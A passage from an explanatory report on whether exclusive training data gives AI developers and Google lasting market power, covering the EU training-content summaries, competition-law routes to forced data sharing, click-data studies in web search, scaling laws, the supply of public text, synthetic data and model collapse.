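# Training Data, Lasting Market Power and the Essential Facilities Doctrine

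## What counts as training data, and what the two questions ask

Training data is the text, images, records or interactions from which a machine-learning model learns. AI developers copy it from the public web, license it from publishers, record it from their own users, pay professionals to write it, and generate it with other models. Anyone can download some of this material, but the rest is held privately by individual companies. Competition authorities in several countries worry that a few large firms could use this private data to dominate the AI industry.

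The worry about training data raises two questions. The economic question is whether holding data that rivals lack gives a developer an advantage they cannot overcome. The legal question is whether competition law should force the holder to share that data. A yes to the economic question does not settle the legal one, though people often confuse the two. American law lets a company keep a monopoly that it won with a better product, so a real and lasting data advantage may be lawful. And some legal tools for opening up data do not require proof that the data is indispensable to rivals.

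### The kinds of data

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of what they trained on. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, which covers every stage of training. Two completed examples are OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both report more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text.

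Developers get public web text by downloading existing collections and by running their own crawlers, programs that visit websites and copy what they find. OpenAI and Anthropic both name Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, as one of the collections they use. OpenAI dates its own crawled material from about March 2013 to May 2026, and Anthropic from March 2024 to July 2026. A newcomer can download Common Crawl too, but it cannot get pages that have since disappeared or blocked crawlers unless an archive kept them.

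Licensed content is harder to define. Anthropic answers yes to the form's question about commercial licences and separately lists printed texts it acquired. OpenAI ticks "Other" and describes broad partnerships that may include the right to show a partner's content in its products, access to private archives, or both. It says it does not pursue partnerships solely for data that is already public.

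User logs are records of what people do with a product. OpenAI may train on ChatGPT conversations and on sessions in Codex, its coding tool, subject to users' privacy settings. Anthropic uses chats and coding sessions where users allow it, and may also use data from its own employees' work with unreleased models. Default settings matter a good deal. Anthropic used to train on chats only if users opted in, but since September 2025 it may do so unless they opt out, according to Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. An older example of user logs is click-and-query data, which records what people typed into a search engine, what it showed them and what they did next.

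People also make some data specifically for training. OpenAI hired experienced professionals to produce examples of real office work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes paid workers who choose between the model's outputs, check its safety and try to make it misbehave.

Synthetic data comes from a model or program instead of from people or the world. OpenAI generated some of GPT-6 Astra's training data with its earlier models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. It also used specialised models to fill in subjects, languages and tasks where other data is scarce. A company with strong older models therefore already has a source of synthetic data that a newcomer has to build or buy.

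These summaries omit the most useful figure, the share of training data that came from each kind of source. The Commission does not ask for it, and asks for size only in three very broad bands, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of GPT-6 Astra's training data came from public pages and how much from private chats. Compliance is also patchy, and the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that none of the published summaries mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training.

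### Pre-training and post-training

Pre-training is the first and largest stage. The model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and its parameters (internal numbers) are then adjusted slightly to make the token that actually follows more likely next time. This is repeated across trillions of tokens. The text itself supplies the answers, so nobody has to label it, and developers can use almost any text they can lawfully get. Most of the expense is computing power and staff. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) cites an estimate of over $100 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

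Post-training makes the pre-trained model useful. Developers train the model on worked examples of good answers. People also compare two of its outputs, and training then makes the kind they preferred more likely. Developers also train it on tasks that a program can grade, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. Post-training takes far less data than pre-training, but each item costs more, and less of the data is public. Vipra and Korinek point out that the best data for a specialised use often belongs to the customer. For example, a hospital group already holds its own treatment records, while an AI developer that wanted to provide healthcare itself would have to acquire such records.

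### Three tests for a data moat

A data moat is an advantage from holding data that rivals cannot obtain, replace or do without. Three tests decide whether a particular body of data is one:

1. Can rivals obtain the data, by collecting, buying or downloading it?
2. Can they substitute for it, with other data or a different technique?
3. Does more of it still improve the product at the scale rivals have reached?

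The data is a moat only if the answers are no, no and yes. Abbott (2026), in *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance*, comes close to the first two questions when he asks whether rivals can "obtain, generate, license, substitute, or work around" the data they need.

The third test needs some arithmetic because returns to data, the improvement from each further unit, usually fall as data grows. Suppose, for illustration, that a product's error rate equals one divided by the square root of the number of examples. A rival with 10,000 examples has an error rate of 1%, and a leader with a million has 0.1%. Customers would notice that gap of 0.9 percentage points. If both companies then get a hundred times as much data, the rival's error rate falls to 0.1% and the leader's to 0.01%. The leader still has a hundred times more data than the rival, but its lead has shrunk to 0.09 points. Researchers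 have measured curves of this general type for language models and call them scaling laws. The rival's position on the curve is what matters, and one can learn little about it from the size of the leader's dataset.

Counting examples can also mislead because it ignores their quality. In *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a 2026 law-journal article, Abbott and Marar consider face recognition for a large American city. They expect a system trained on 100,000 varied faces to give more accurate results than one trained on a million faces of a single gender or race. The example is persuasive about quality, but it does not help much with the case that worries regulators, where one company has data that is both better and more plentiful.

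The results of all three tests can change over time. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, describe a data feedback loop in which software developers build on a popular model, their customers' data flows back to its owner, the model improves, and more developers choose it. If the loop is strong, a rival that is close enough today could fall behind in two years. The loop's strength has to be measured, and it differs between web search and chatbots.

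### Cheap to share, costly to collect

Economists call data non-rivalrous because many people can use the same data at once. A company can give a competitor a copy of its records and still have them, which it can't do with a barrel of oil. Stucke and Ezrachi note that personal data is often non-rivalrous but that controlling it still gives the holder an advantage, since the holder can keep others out with a password, a contract or a ban on automated copying.

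This makes forced sharing look attractive. A copy costs almost nothing (though removing identifying details from personal records costs more), and it lets one more competitor use the data. Collecting the data is the expensive part. Abbott stresses that raw data is rarely worth much until a firm has cleaned, structured, labelled and updated it. If every rival can have the result for the price of a copy, the firm may not collect and prepare data again.

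The strength of that objection depends on the kind of data. A developer that pays doctors to write medical examples would have a reason to stop if it had to share them. Search logs would still accumulate as people used the search engine. Abbott and Marar answer that a platform earns money from its exclusive data, so sharing would also weaken its reason to improve the service. That is possible, but the platform would still have to compete for users and advertisers.

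### Market power and four legal routes

Market power is the ability to raise prices or let quality slip without losing so many customers that doing so becomes unprofitable. Having it is not illegal in the United States. In *Grinnell* (1966), a case that Abbott and Marar rely on, the Supreme Court accepted monopoly that comes from "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". Market power alone is not enough for the law to open a company's data to its rivals, which it can do in four ways.

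The most direct route is a duty to share an essential facility, an asset that rivals need in order to compete and cannot reproduce. Courts set a high bar for this duty because the owner's only fault is refusing to deal, and companies are normally free to choose whom they supply. In *Trinko* (2004), the US Supreme Court warned that compelled sharing may discourage both the monopolist and the rival from investing. EU courts have generally required the asset to be indispensable, meaning that it has no actual or potential substitute. This route follows the first two moat tests quite closely.

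A court can also order access as a remedy after some other violation. Suppose a company paid phone makers to shut out competing search engines and gathered extra data as a result. The judge may order it to share some of that data to restore competition. The order would be based on the illegal conduct and its effects, so the rivals need not show that the data is irreplaceable. The US order against Google over search data is an example.

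Standing regulation applies whether or not a company has broken the law. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) places duties on large platforms that the European Commission has designated, and one of those duties concerns search data. Legislators made the main judgement in advance, which avoids years of litigation, but the rule may no longer fit if the market changes.

Finally, an authority that reviews a merger can block it or accept conditions, such as a promise to keep supplying data to competitors. The concern is input foreclosure, in which the merged firm withholds something its rivals need. Merger review applies only when there is a deal, so it does not reach a company that gathered all its data itself.

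### The main positions

In 2023, when few companies could build a leading model, Vipra and Korinek expected the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one producer can serve more cheaply than several, mainly because training a model is very expensive and running it once more is cheap. They expected intense competition among less advanced models. They listed data among the scarce inputs and thought the large technology companies held most of the valuable private data, but they considered the effect of user feedback relatively minor at that stage. They wanted regulators to keep the market open to new entrants and perhaps to treat the leading developers like utilities, with equal access rights for customers. Their publisher, the Brookings Institution, discloses support from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, though those companies are unlikely to have wanted these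 proposals.

Abbott and Marar, of the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, take the opposite view. They argue that data is not currently a barrier to entry because developers can scrape it, buy it or generate it. They point out that OpenAI built the most popular chatbot even though Google had far more user data, and that 17 laboratories had surpassed the original GPT-4 by November 2024. That count comes from a later paper by Korinek and Vipra, but it weakens their 2023 forecast less than it seems to, because GPT-4's performance was behind the frontier by then. A market can also remain concentrated after new firms enter. By Abbott and Marar's own figures, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, both built on OpenAI's technology, together had 73.9% of the chatbot market in December 2025.

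Their conclusion also depends heavily on their definition of a barrier. They count an entry cost as a barrier only if it leaves consumers worse off than the intervention meant to cure it would. Even data that no rival could ever match would therefore not be a barrier if the remedy were bad enough, so the definition partly turns the economic question into the legal one.

Abbott restates the case alone on the website Truth on the Market, so the essay and the article are best counted as one position. He mainly argues that data can be valuable without being indispensable. He cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the lead of the best closed models over the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, fell on some benchmarks from 8.04% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025. He reasons that the gap should have held or grown if private data were decisive. The narrowing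 is decent evidence against a lasting competitive advantage in general-purpose models, but it does not isolate the effect of data. Some of it may have come from distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Abbott opposes essential-facility duties and heavy regulation in advance, but he accepts antitrust action against harmful mergers and against exclusive contracts that cut rivals off from indispensable inputs.

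Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data, Layered Power*, thinks this way of arguing misses the problem because it looks at one dataset at a time. She directs the journalism centre at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration, and submitted the working paper to a Knight-Georgetown Institute conference. In her account, a large firm's own user data forms the base, licensed content amplifies it, and control of gateways such as search brings in public content on the firm's terms. For example, a publisher that refuses to let Google use its pages for AI answers may fear for its place in Google's search results. Synthetic data does not remove this advantage, because making good synthetic data requires a good model, which must first be trained on the other kinds of data.

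If she is right, a dataset could fail all three moat tests on its own and still matter in combination. But her framework is conceptual, and confirming it would require measuring how much one layer adds to another. She also accepts that licensed data is unlikely to be decisive while exclusivity between a content owner and an AI developer remains "extraordinarily rare", as it was in the deals she reviewed.

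## Web search: how much Google's click-and-query data is worth

Web search is the best place to look for a data moat. Google has handled at least 80% of American searches since 2009, and every search leaves a record that can improve later results. A federal court and several groups of economists have reached different answers about what those records are worth, mostly because they compare Google with different rivals.

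### How a search engine uses the data

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), which found Google to be an illegal monopolist, describes the four main steps in how a search engine works. Google uses data from its users in all four.

A search engine first crawls the web, using a program that copies pages and follows their links to find more. The program cannot copy the whole web every hour, so Google uses data on how popular sites are to decide which ones to copy and how often. Google needs to copy a major newspaper's site more often than a site with few visitors.

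The copies then go into an index, a database that the engine can search quickly. Google uses past queries to learn which subjects the index has to cover. User data also helps it decide which pages belong in the parts it rebuilds most often. Witnesses at the trial disagreed about how much clicks matter at this stage.

When someone types a query, a search engine retrieves tens of thousands of pages that might answer it. Many queries contain mistakes or use different words from the pages that would answer them. If thousands of people misspell a name and then retype it correctly, Google can correct the next person's spelling automatically.

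In the last step, ranking, Google scores several hundred pages and shows the best ten or so. One of its main ranking systems, Navboost, relies on 13 months of records of which pages people clicked after each query. Google also records how quickly people return to the results page, since a user who returns at once probably didn't find what they wanted. Clicks are especially useful when a query is ambiguous. *ORCAS* (2020), a paper that introduced a public collection of search clicks, uses the example of "panda", which could mean an animal, a film, a song or a restaurant. A search engine can tell which meaning most people have in mind from their clicks, but not from the text of the pages.

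Some queries need much more data than others. A search engine soon has enough clicks to send people who type "facebook" to the right page. A rare query might have produced only five clicks in a year, three on one page and two on another, which is hardly enough to rank them. Local queries have a similar problem because the right answer depends on the place. Clicks from Berlin do not help an engine find a late-night pharmacy for someone in Munich, so it has to divide its data among towns. Queries about recent events have either no click history or a misleading one. For example, last year's clicks on a tournament's results point to last year's winner. An engine with more traffic collects enough new clicks sooner.

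### How far ahead Google is

Microsoft's Bing is Google's largest rival and had about 6% of American queries in 2020. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. Bing would need over 17 years to collect as much data as Google collects in 13 months. Many of the earliest clicks would be useless by then, so Bing cannot catch up by waiting.

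The court also relied on a comparison by Michael Whinston, the government's economic expert, of 3.7 million different phrases that people had typed into Google and Bing. Of these, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing, leaving about 2% on both. On mobile devices, 98.4% appeared only on Google.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Proposed Findings of Fact* (2024, under *Google's Contracts Harm Competition In The General Search Services Market*) dates the comparison to 10–16 February 2020. It also gives the number of phrases as "3,708 million", a thousand times the court's figure. The larger number fits better with the billions of queries Google handles every day, unless Whinston used a sample. The discrepancy does not affect the percentages.

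Those percentages show that, within a given week, Bing often has no clicks of its own for a phrase that Google has seen. They don't measure how much worse Bing's answers are as a result. A question that one person typed once counts as much as "facebook", and an engine with about 16 times Bing's traffic will inevitably see more one-off questions. Bing may also have seen the same question in slightly different words.

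The court described a feedback loop involving both data and money. Better results attract users and advertisers, and Google uses the advertising revenue to pay Apple and other companies to make it the default search engine, which brings in more data. Google could therefore stay ahead even if the data contributed little, because its revenue alone would let it outbid rivals for default status.

### Whether more data improves results

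Economists Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker studied a change in how long a search engine kept records about individual users, and found no sign that shorter retention made its results worse. This suggests that old personal records add little. But a large search engine that deletes old records still has plenty of new ones, so the finding does not show how much a small engine would gain from more data.

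Schaefer and Sapi (2019), in *Data Network Effects*, had more detailed records and did find a benefit. They studied about 80 million Yahoo searches from July 2010, made by some 29 million users and covering 67,000 different phrases. They counted a search as successful if the user's last click was on the top result. Results improved as more people searched for a phrase, and improved faster when Yahoo already had more data about those people. A click from someone with a long history is more informative because the engine can apply it to other users with similar tastes.

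The published version, *Complementarities in learning from data* (2023), warns that ignoring this effect may lead people to underestimate the advantage of scale. But the data is old, and nobody varied the amount experimentally, so phrases that attracted Yahoo's regular users may have differed from other phrases in ways that also affected the results.

Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, avoided that problem by running an experiment with Cliqz, a small privacy-focused search engine in Munich that announced its closure soon afterwards. Cliqz kept its algorithm and index fixed and produced results for the same 5,000 queries using 12 different amounts of its click data, from 0.1% to 100%. If ten people had clicked a page after a query, the 50% version included five of those clicks and the 1% version included none.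 Raters who did not know where the results came from then scored them for 493 of the queries on a seven-point scale.

For popular queries, result quality stopped improving at about 20% of Cliqz's data, and the results were about as good as Google's. Rare queries, which Cliqz saw about once a week each, made up 74% of the traffic. Their results were much worse, and were still improving when all the data was used. Google's results were only slightly worse for rare queries than for popular ones.

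This is the strongest evidence that a small search engine suffers from a lack of data. It does not prove that Cliqz would have matched Google with Google's data, because the experiment could only take data away, and Klein and colleagues say this question remains open. They conclude that making large search engines share data is necessary for more competition but probably not sufficient. "Necessary" seems too strong, since they did not test whether a better algorithm could have made up for the missing data.

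A Chinese field experiment supports this. In *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, Lei, Chen and Sen cut off a smaller search engine's access to a data service from the market leader. Klein and colleagues report that clicks on the smaller engine's search suggestions, the completions shown as users type, fell by 4.6%. Suggestions are only one part of a search engine, but the experiment measures the value of a leader's data to a real competitor.

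### Why the same data helps a small engine more

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, a revision of a 2025 working paper, estimated returns to data from Bing's internal logs. They took 43,991 phrases that were new to Bing and followed them for a year. As searches for a phrase accumulated, they measured how much more often people clicked the top result. By their estimates, when the number of past searches for a phrase rises from *a* to *b*, the click rate rises by

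0.0056 × (*b*^0.0542 − *a*^0.0542) / 0.0542

Suppose a small engine has seen a phrase 100 times, a large one has seen it 10,000 times, and the formula holds for both. If each then receives 1,000 more searches for the phrase, the small engine's click rate rises by about 1.8 percentage points and the large engine's by about 0.09, a twentieth as much. The gap between their click rates shrinks from about 3.8 points to 2.0. The large engine would need roughly 56,000 extra searches to gain 1.8 points.

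Google has argued from this kind of pattern that extra scale matters little. That is reasonable for common phrases, but people also keep searching for phrases on which a search engine has little data. Allcott and colleagues found that more than 38.7% of Bing searches over 12 months were for phrases searched fewer than 100 times. Even a large engine still gains a good deal from each extra search for those phrases.

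### What Google's data would do for Bing

Allcott and colleagues estimate that Google's click-and-query data would raise the share of Bing searches that lead to a click on the top result from 23.5% to 24.8%. In their simulation of the American desktop market, Google's market share stays at 88.9% after it shares the data. The simulation also includes the data feedback loop, which increased the effect of other policies on market shares by only about 1%.

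Sharing does so little in the simulation partly because users barely respond to better results. The evidence is a field experiment that 1,461 American desktop users completed. A browser extension reversed the order of Bing's results for some of them without their knowledge. Bing's market share in that group fell by 3.4 percentage points, but the true effect could be anywhere from zero to nine points. When Allcott and colleagues reran the simulation with the strongest response their data allows, sharing still mattered much less than removing the inertia and mistaken beliefs that keep people from using Bing.

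They call their analysis of data sharing more speculative than the rest of their work because it assumes that what holds for new phrases holds for others. Microsoft supplied the logs, three of the five authors used to work at Microsoft Research, and a fourth has consulted for Google in litigation. Microsoft would presumably like to have Google's data, so the finding that the data would do little for Bing does not seem to serve Microsoft's interests.

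Google's expert witness, Edward Fox, had reached a similar conclusion at the trial. He retrained several of Google's ranking systems on roughly as much data as Bing has, ran them on a sample of mobile queries and had people rate the results. He attributed only 2.9% of the quality gap between Google and Bing to the amount of data.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia gave Fox's experiment little weight. It reasoned that if Fox were right, Google would have followed up the experiment and stopped paying to store so much data. Google's failure to do so is some evidence that the data is valuable, but companies keep data for many reasons. The court's better objection was that Google had designed the ranking systems using data that Bing never had, and retraining them on less data cannot undo that. This also limits what sharing can achieve now, because Bing would receive the data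 without the years of development that went with it.

These results are compatible with the Cliqz experiment because Cliqz was tiny, while Microsoft has run its own search engine since 2005 and began pooling data with Yahoo in 2009. The court found that Bing's results on desktop computers were nearly as good as Google's, so Allcott and colleagues studied a case where Google's data could improve little. The data could be worth more to Bing on phones, where Bing had 1.3% of queries in 2020. Fox's experiment is the only one of these studies to test that, and he still found a small effect.

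### Other reasons for Google's lead

In 2021 Google paid Apple, phone makers and other partners $26.3 billion to make it the default search engine. About half of American queries came through those defaults. Defaults affect what people use: 80% of searches in Microsoft's Edge browser go to Bing, the default there. But Google gets 80% of all searches on Windows computers, which come with Edge. Many of those searches now go through Google's Chrome browser, but Google already had an 80% share when it launched Chrome in 2008. When the Firefox browser changed its default from Google to Yahoo in 2014, most users went back to Google. The court concluded that defaults have less effect when the alternative is a well-known, high-quality product.

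Brand and habit matter as well. When Allcott and colleagues asked Google users to choose a search engine and helped them set it up, only 1.2% chose Bing. They offered another group $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% accepted. Of those who switched, 33% kept Bing when free to choose again, and most of these said it was better than they had expected. Many Google users therefore seem to prefer Google partly because they have never tried Bing.

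Another group received $10 to make Bing their default for two days. Two months later, Bing still had a 46% market share among those who had accepted. When asked why they had stayed with Bing, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, and 38% said they wanted to keep it.

By these estimates, Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24% if all users were attentive, well informed and able to switch without effort. Google would still have about three-quarters of the market, so most people appear to prefer it. Some of that preference probably exists because Google used data to build a better product, but nobody has separated the contribution of data from that of good engineering.

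The cost of building a search engine is also a large barrier. Google estimated in 2020 that Apple would have to spend about $20 billion to reproduce the infrastructure behind its search engine. Microsoft has invested nearly $100 billion in search over two decades and still trails far behind, partly because it was slow to move into mobile search. In his later remedies ruling in *United States v. Google LLC*, Mehta (2025) accepted that the default contracts were not the only reason Google kept its monopoly, but maintained that they had left rivals "starved of scale".

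### Applying the three tests

Rivals cannot obtain Google's records without its cooperation. Cliqz partly got around this by using its browser and a Firefox extension to collect anonymised records of what people did on any search engine, including Google. But it could only learn from people who installed its software. Researchers can download some public click data, though it may be of little use to a competitor. For example, *ORCAS* notes that a set of 35 million search sessions from the Russian search engine Yandex cannot support a competing search engine because it has identification numbers in place of web addresses.

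Other techniques can replace some of the data. Google's older ranking systems learned from up to a trillion examples of user behaviour, whereas some newer ones need about a billion because they can apply what they learn from one query to similar ones. Neeva, a start-up led by a former Google search executive, used machine learning to correct spelling with less user data, and by 2022 it answered about 60% of queries with its own systems. It closed its search engine in 2023 after failing to attract and keep enough users.

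The court found in 2024 that language models had reduced but not removed the need for user data. Its evidence came from a trial in late 2023, and the models have improved a great deal since then. Mehta found that by September 2025 tens of millions of people were asking chatbots for information they would once have looked up on a search engine, but were not yet using them much to reach a particular website or to shop.

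More data still improves a small engine's results for rare queries, which make up most of its traffic. For Bing on desktop computers, the improvement would be slight. Google's click-and-query data therefore protects it from small and new search engines, unless language models can now make up for the data they lack, but there is little evidence that it protects Google from Bing. The US and EU orders that make Google share search data would improve search quality most at companies with few users, which would still have to persuade people to try their services.

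## Text for pre-training language models: scaling, scarcity and synthetic data

Most pre-training text is public, unlike Google's click records, which only Google has. A lasting advantage from data would therefore have to come from private material, such as posts and messages on social networks. Whether that material gives its holder such an advantage depends on how much more text improves a model and on what developers without it can use instead.

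### The scaling law

Researchers measure progress in pre-training by loss, which falls as a model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over a large sample of text. A model that typically gives the right token a one-in-seven chance has a loss of about 1.95.

At DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on between 5 and 500 billion tokens. They found that a simple formula described the results:

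loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model with unlimited data would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked the constants. They work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. They recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph, and fitted the formula again. Their constants differ a good deal from the originals, mainly because DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, as the original team confirmed. The constants for the data term, and what they imply for D of one and ten trillion, are:

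| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| b | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Data penalty at 1 trillion tokens | 0.1566 | 0.0850 |
| Data penalty at 10 trillion tokens | 0.0813 | 0.0366 |
| Fall in loss | 0.0753 | 0.0484 |

Going from one trillion to ten trillion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.075 or 0.048. Another tenfold increase, to 100 trillion, would lower it by only 0.039 or 0.021.

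All these figures are extrapolations. According to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), the recovered runs stop at about 318 billion tokens. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, found that ordinary choices about how to train the models and fit the curve can significantly change the conclusions. The two columns are best read as a rough range.

### What ten times the text is worth

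A fall in loss of 0.05 or 0.08 matters in practice. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same computing power to train Chinchilla, which had only 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, more than seven points above Gopher. Yet the formula puts the difference in their loss at only 0.046 with the original constants, or 0.026 with the re-fit. A rival with a tenth of the leader's text, but the same model and methods, would get noticeably worse results.

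The rival could try to compensate with a larger model. Suppose the leader trains a model with 100 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens and the rival has only one trillion tokens. With the re-fitted constants, the rival could match the leader's loss by using about 2.5 trillion parameters. Training would take about two and a half times as much computing power as the leader's model, and producing each answer would take roughly 25 times as much. With the original constants, no practical size would be enough, because limited model size adds only about 0.075 to the leader's loss, which is less than the rival's shortage of text adds to its own. Whether computing power can replace text at this scale depends on which constants are used, and this matters more for competition than the difference in their estimates of the gap.

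Extra text is also expensive to use. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase model size in proportion to the amount of text, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a company that obtains ten times as much text needs a hundred times as much computing power to make the best use of it.

The formula ignores the quality of the text, holds the training method fixed and leaves out post-training. Most importantly for competition, a tenfold gap between leading developers is hypothetical. OpenAI and Anthropic both report more than ten trillion tokens, and Meta used 15 trillion for its Llama 3 model in 2024.

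### How much public text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho et al., 2024) estimates the stock of public text written by people. It multiplies the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion, by the average amount of plain text on a page. The median estimate is 510 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, a free web archive, holds about 130 trillion tokens.

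Much web text is junk or repetition. Villalobos and colleagues judged that between 10% and 40% of it is worth keeping after duplicates are removed. They then adjusted upwards because developers can train on the good text several times, which gave an effective stock of around 300 trillion tokens. If past trends continue, the largest training runs will use all of it between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. This would happen a year or two earlier if developers trained small models on unusually large amounts of text, which makes the finished models cheaper to run. The forecast has already changed once, since in 2022 the same group expected high-quality text to run out by 2024.

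Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, says that training sets for general-purpose models had recently grown by a factor of 2.7 a year. At that rate, a developer that used 15 trillion tokens in 2024 would need about 300 trillion in 2027. Outsiders can't check whether any developer's training sets are growing that fast, because the top size band in the EU's public summaries covers everything from 10 trillion tokens up.

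Scarcity is the best argument that private text could give a company a lasting advantage. If every leading developer has used all the good public text, whoever owns more could pull ahead. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens, and that messaging services such as WhatsApp hold about the same. Adding all of it to the public web would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so quickly. They also doubt that anyone could use it all, because training on private messages would be a grave breach of privacy, the average social media post is worse training material than the average web page, and the text is split among several companies.

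The scaling law gives another reason for doubt. If one company could add a quadrillion tokens of equal quality to the 300 trillion available to everyone, the formula predicts that its model's loss would fall by only 0.011 with the original constants, or 0.004 with the re-fit. Both figures are well below the difference between Gopher and Chinchilla. The exact numbers mean little, because they extrapolate thousands of times beyond the training runs used to fit the formula. But the curve would have to change shape for the volume of text to matter much at that point. Private text is more likely to matter for its content, such as medical records or internal company documents, than for its volume.

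Paying people to write new text would not help much with volume. The same group estimates that ten million people typing eight hours a day could produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Training on the same text again

A developer that runs short of text can train on the same text more than once. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues as finding that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as new text, after which the gains shrink rapidly. So a rival with 2.5 trillion good tokens could train almost as if it had ten trillion, though it would need as much computing power as if it did.

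Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how far a developer could get with a fixed amount of text and as much computing power as it liked. They worked at Stanford University with 200 million tokens of web text. With standard methods, extra passes and larger models eventually made the loss worse, because the models began to memorise the text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. Three changes helped:

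- They strengthened weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values that discourages memorising, to as much as 30 times the usual level. Larger models then kept improving, towards an estimated limit of 3.43.
- They trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. Each one picks up somewhat different patterns, and the average of many 300-million-parameter models had a lower limit of 3.34, or 3.27 after further tuning.
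- They combined the two, using many models and making each one larger. The standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result, even with unlimited computing power.

Running many models for every answer would be expensive, so they also trained a single small model to imitate a group of eight. It kept 83% of the benefit.

This is good evidence that developers have been wasting text, which made sense while text was plentiful. It is weaker evidence about the leading models, which train on at least 50,000 times as much text. Kim and colleagues expect the savings to persist at larger scale, but they are extrapolating from small experiments. The leader can use the same methods. They would help a rival that has little text but plenty of computing power, though a small company usually lacks both.

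Careless repetition of training data harms language models. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) kept repeated documents at a tenth of the training tokens and varied only the number of repeats. Models did worst when a moderately large set of documents was repeated many times. In the worst case for the largest model tested, repetition in effect wasted a third of the computing power. Web crawls are full of copied pages, so two developers who start with the same crawl can get quite different results depending on how well they remove duplicates.

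### Text written by models

Models can help with the shortage of text by choosing it, rewriting it or producing it from scratch.

Choosing which text to keep is the most modest of these. A model scores each web page, for example by how predictable the text is, and the developer drops the pages with bad scores. Villalobos and colleagues review work that got the best results by discarding half of an already filtered collection, which left 10% of the original crawl. They think the gains from better selection are modest, and cite a case where better selection helped less than tripling the amount of text would have.

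In rewriting, a model turns an existing page, such as a rambling forum post, into clear prose or questions and answers, and the facts still come from the original. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, and Elon Musk's xAI are among those that have put substantial computing power into large-scale rewriting. To produce text from scratch, developers usually ask a model for a textbook chapter on a given subject. All the facts then come from the model, so its errors end up in the text.

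The most careful comparison is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), by Kang, Ardalani and colleagues at Meta and elsewhere. They trained over 1,000 models on ordinary web text, rewritten web text, generated textbooks and mixtures of these, using models of up to three billion parameters and up to 200 billion tokens of text.

Rewritten text on its own was no better than ordinary web text. But when the training set was large, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Generated textbooks alone were clearly worse than web text. A mixture of one-third textbooks and two-thirds web text beat web text alone once training passed about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two-thirds textbooks did not.

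Some of the gain may arise because the ordinary web text used for comparison was unfiltered. Rewriting a messy page into clean prose has some of the same effect as filtering, so a developer that already filters its text well would probably gain less. Larger models also tolerated synthetic text less well, so the same gains may not hold for frontier models.

Kang and colleagues' results weaken Radsch's objection that making good synthetic data requires a good model. They found that text from larger generators was not necessarily better than text from models with about eight billion parameters, and they made their main datasets with Mistral 7B, a small model that anyone can download. A newcomer can therefore rewrite Common Crawl without owning a leading model, though it still has to pay for the computing power.

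### Model collapse

If models learn from the output of earlier models, their mistakes could build up. Shumailov and colleagues named this "model collapse" in 2023 and published their best-known account of it in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a model, had it generate text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Quality fell with each generation. Rare material disappears first. For example, if a dialect word appears once in ten million words, a sample of a million words will probably miss it, and a model trained only on that sample can never produce it. Over several generations, the text becomes uniform and eventually stops making sense.

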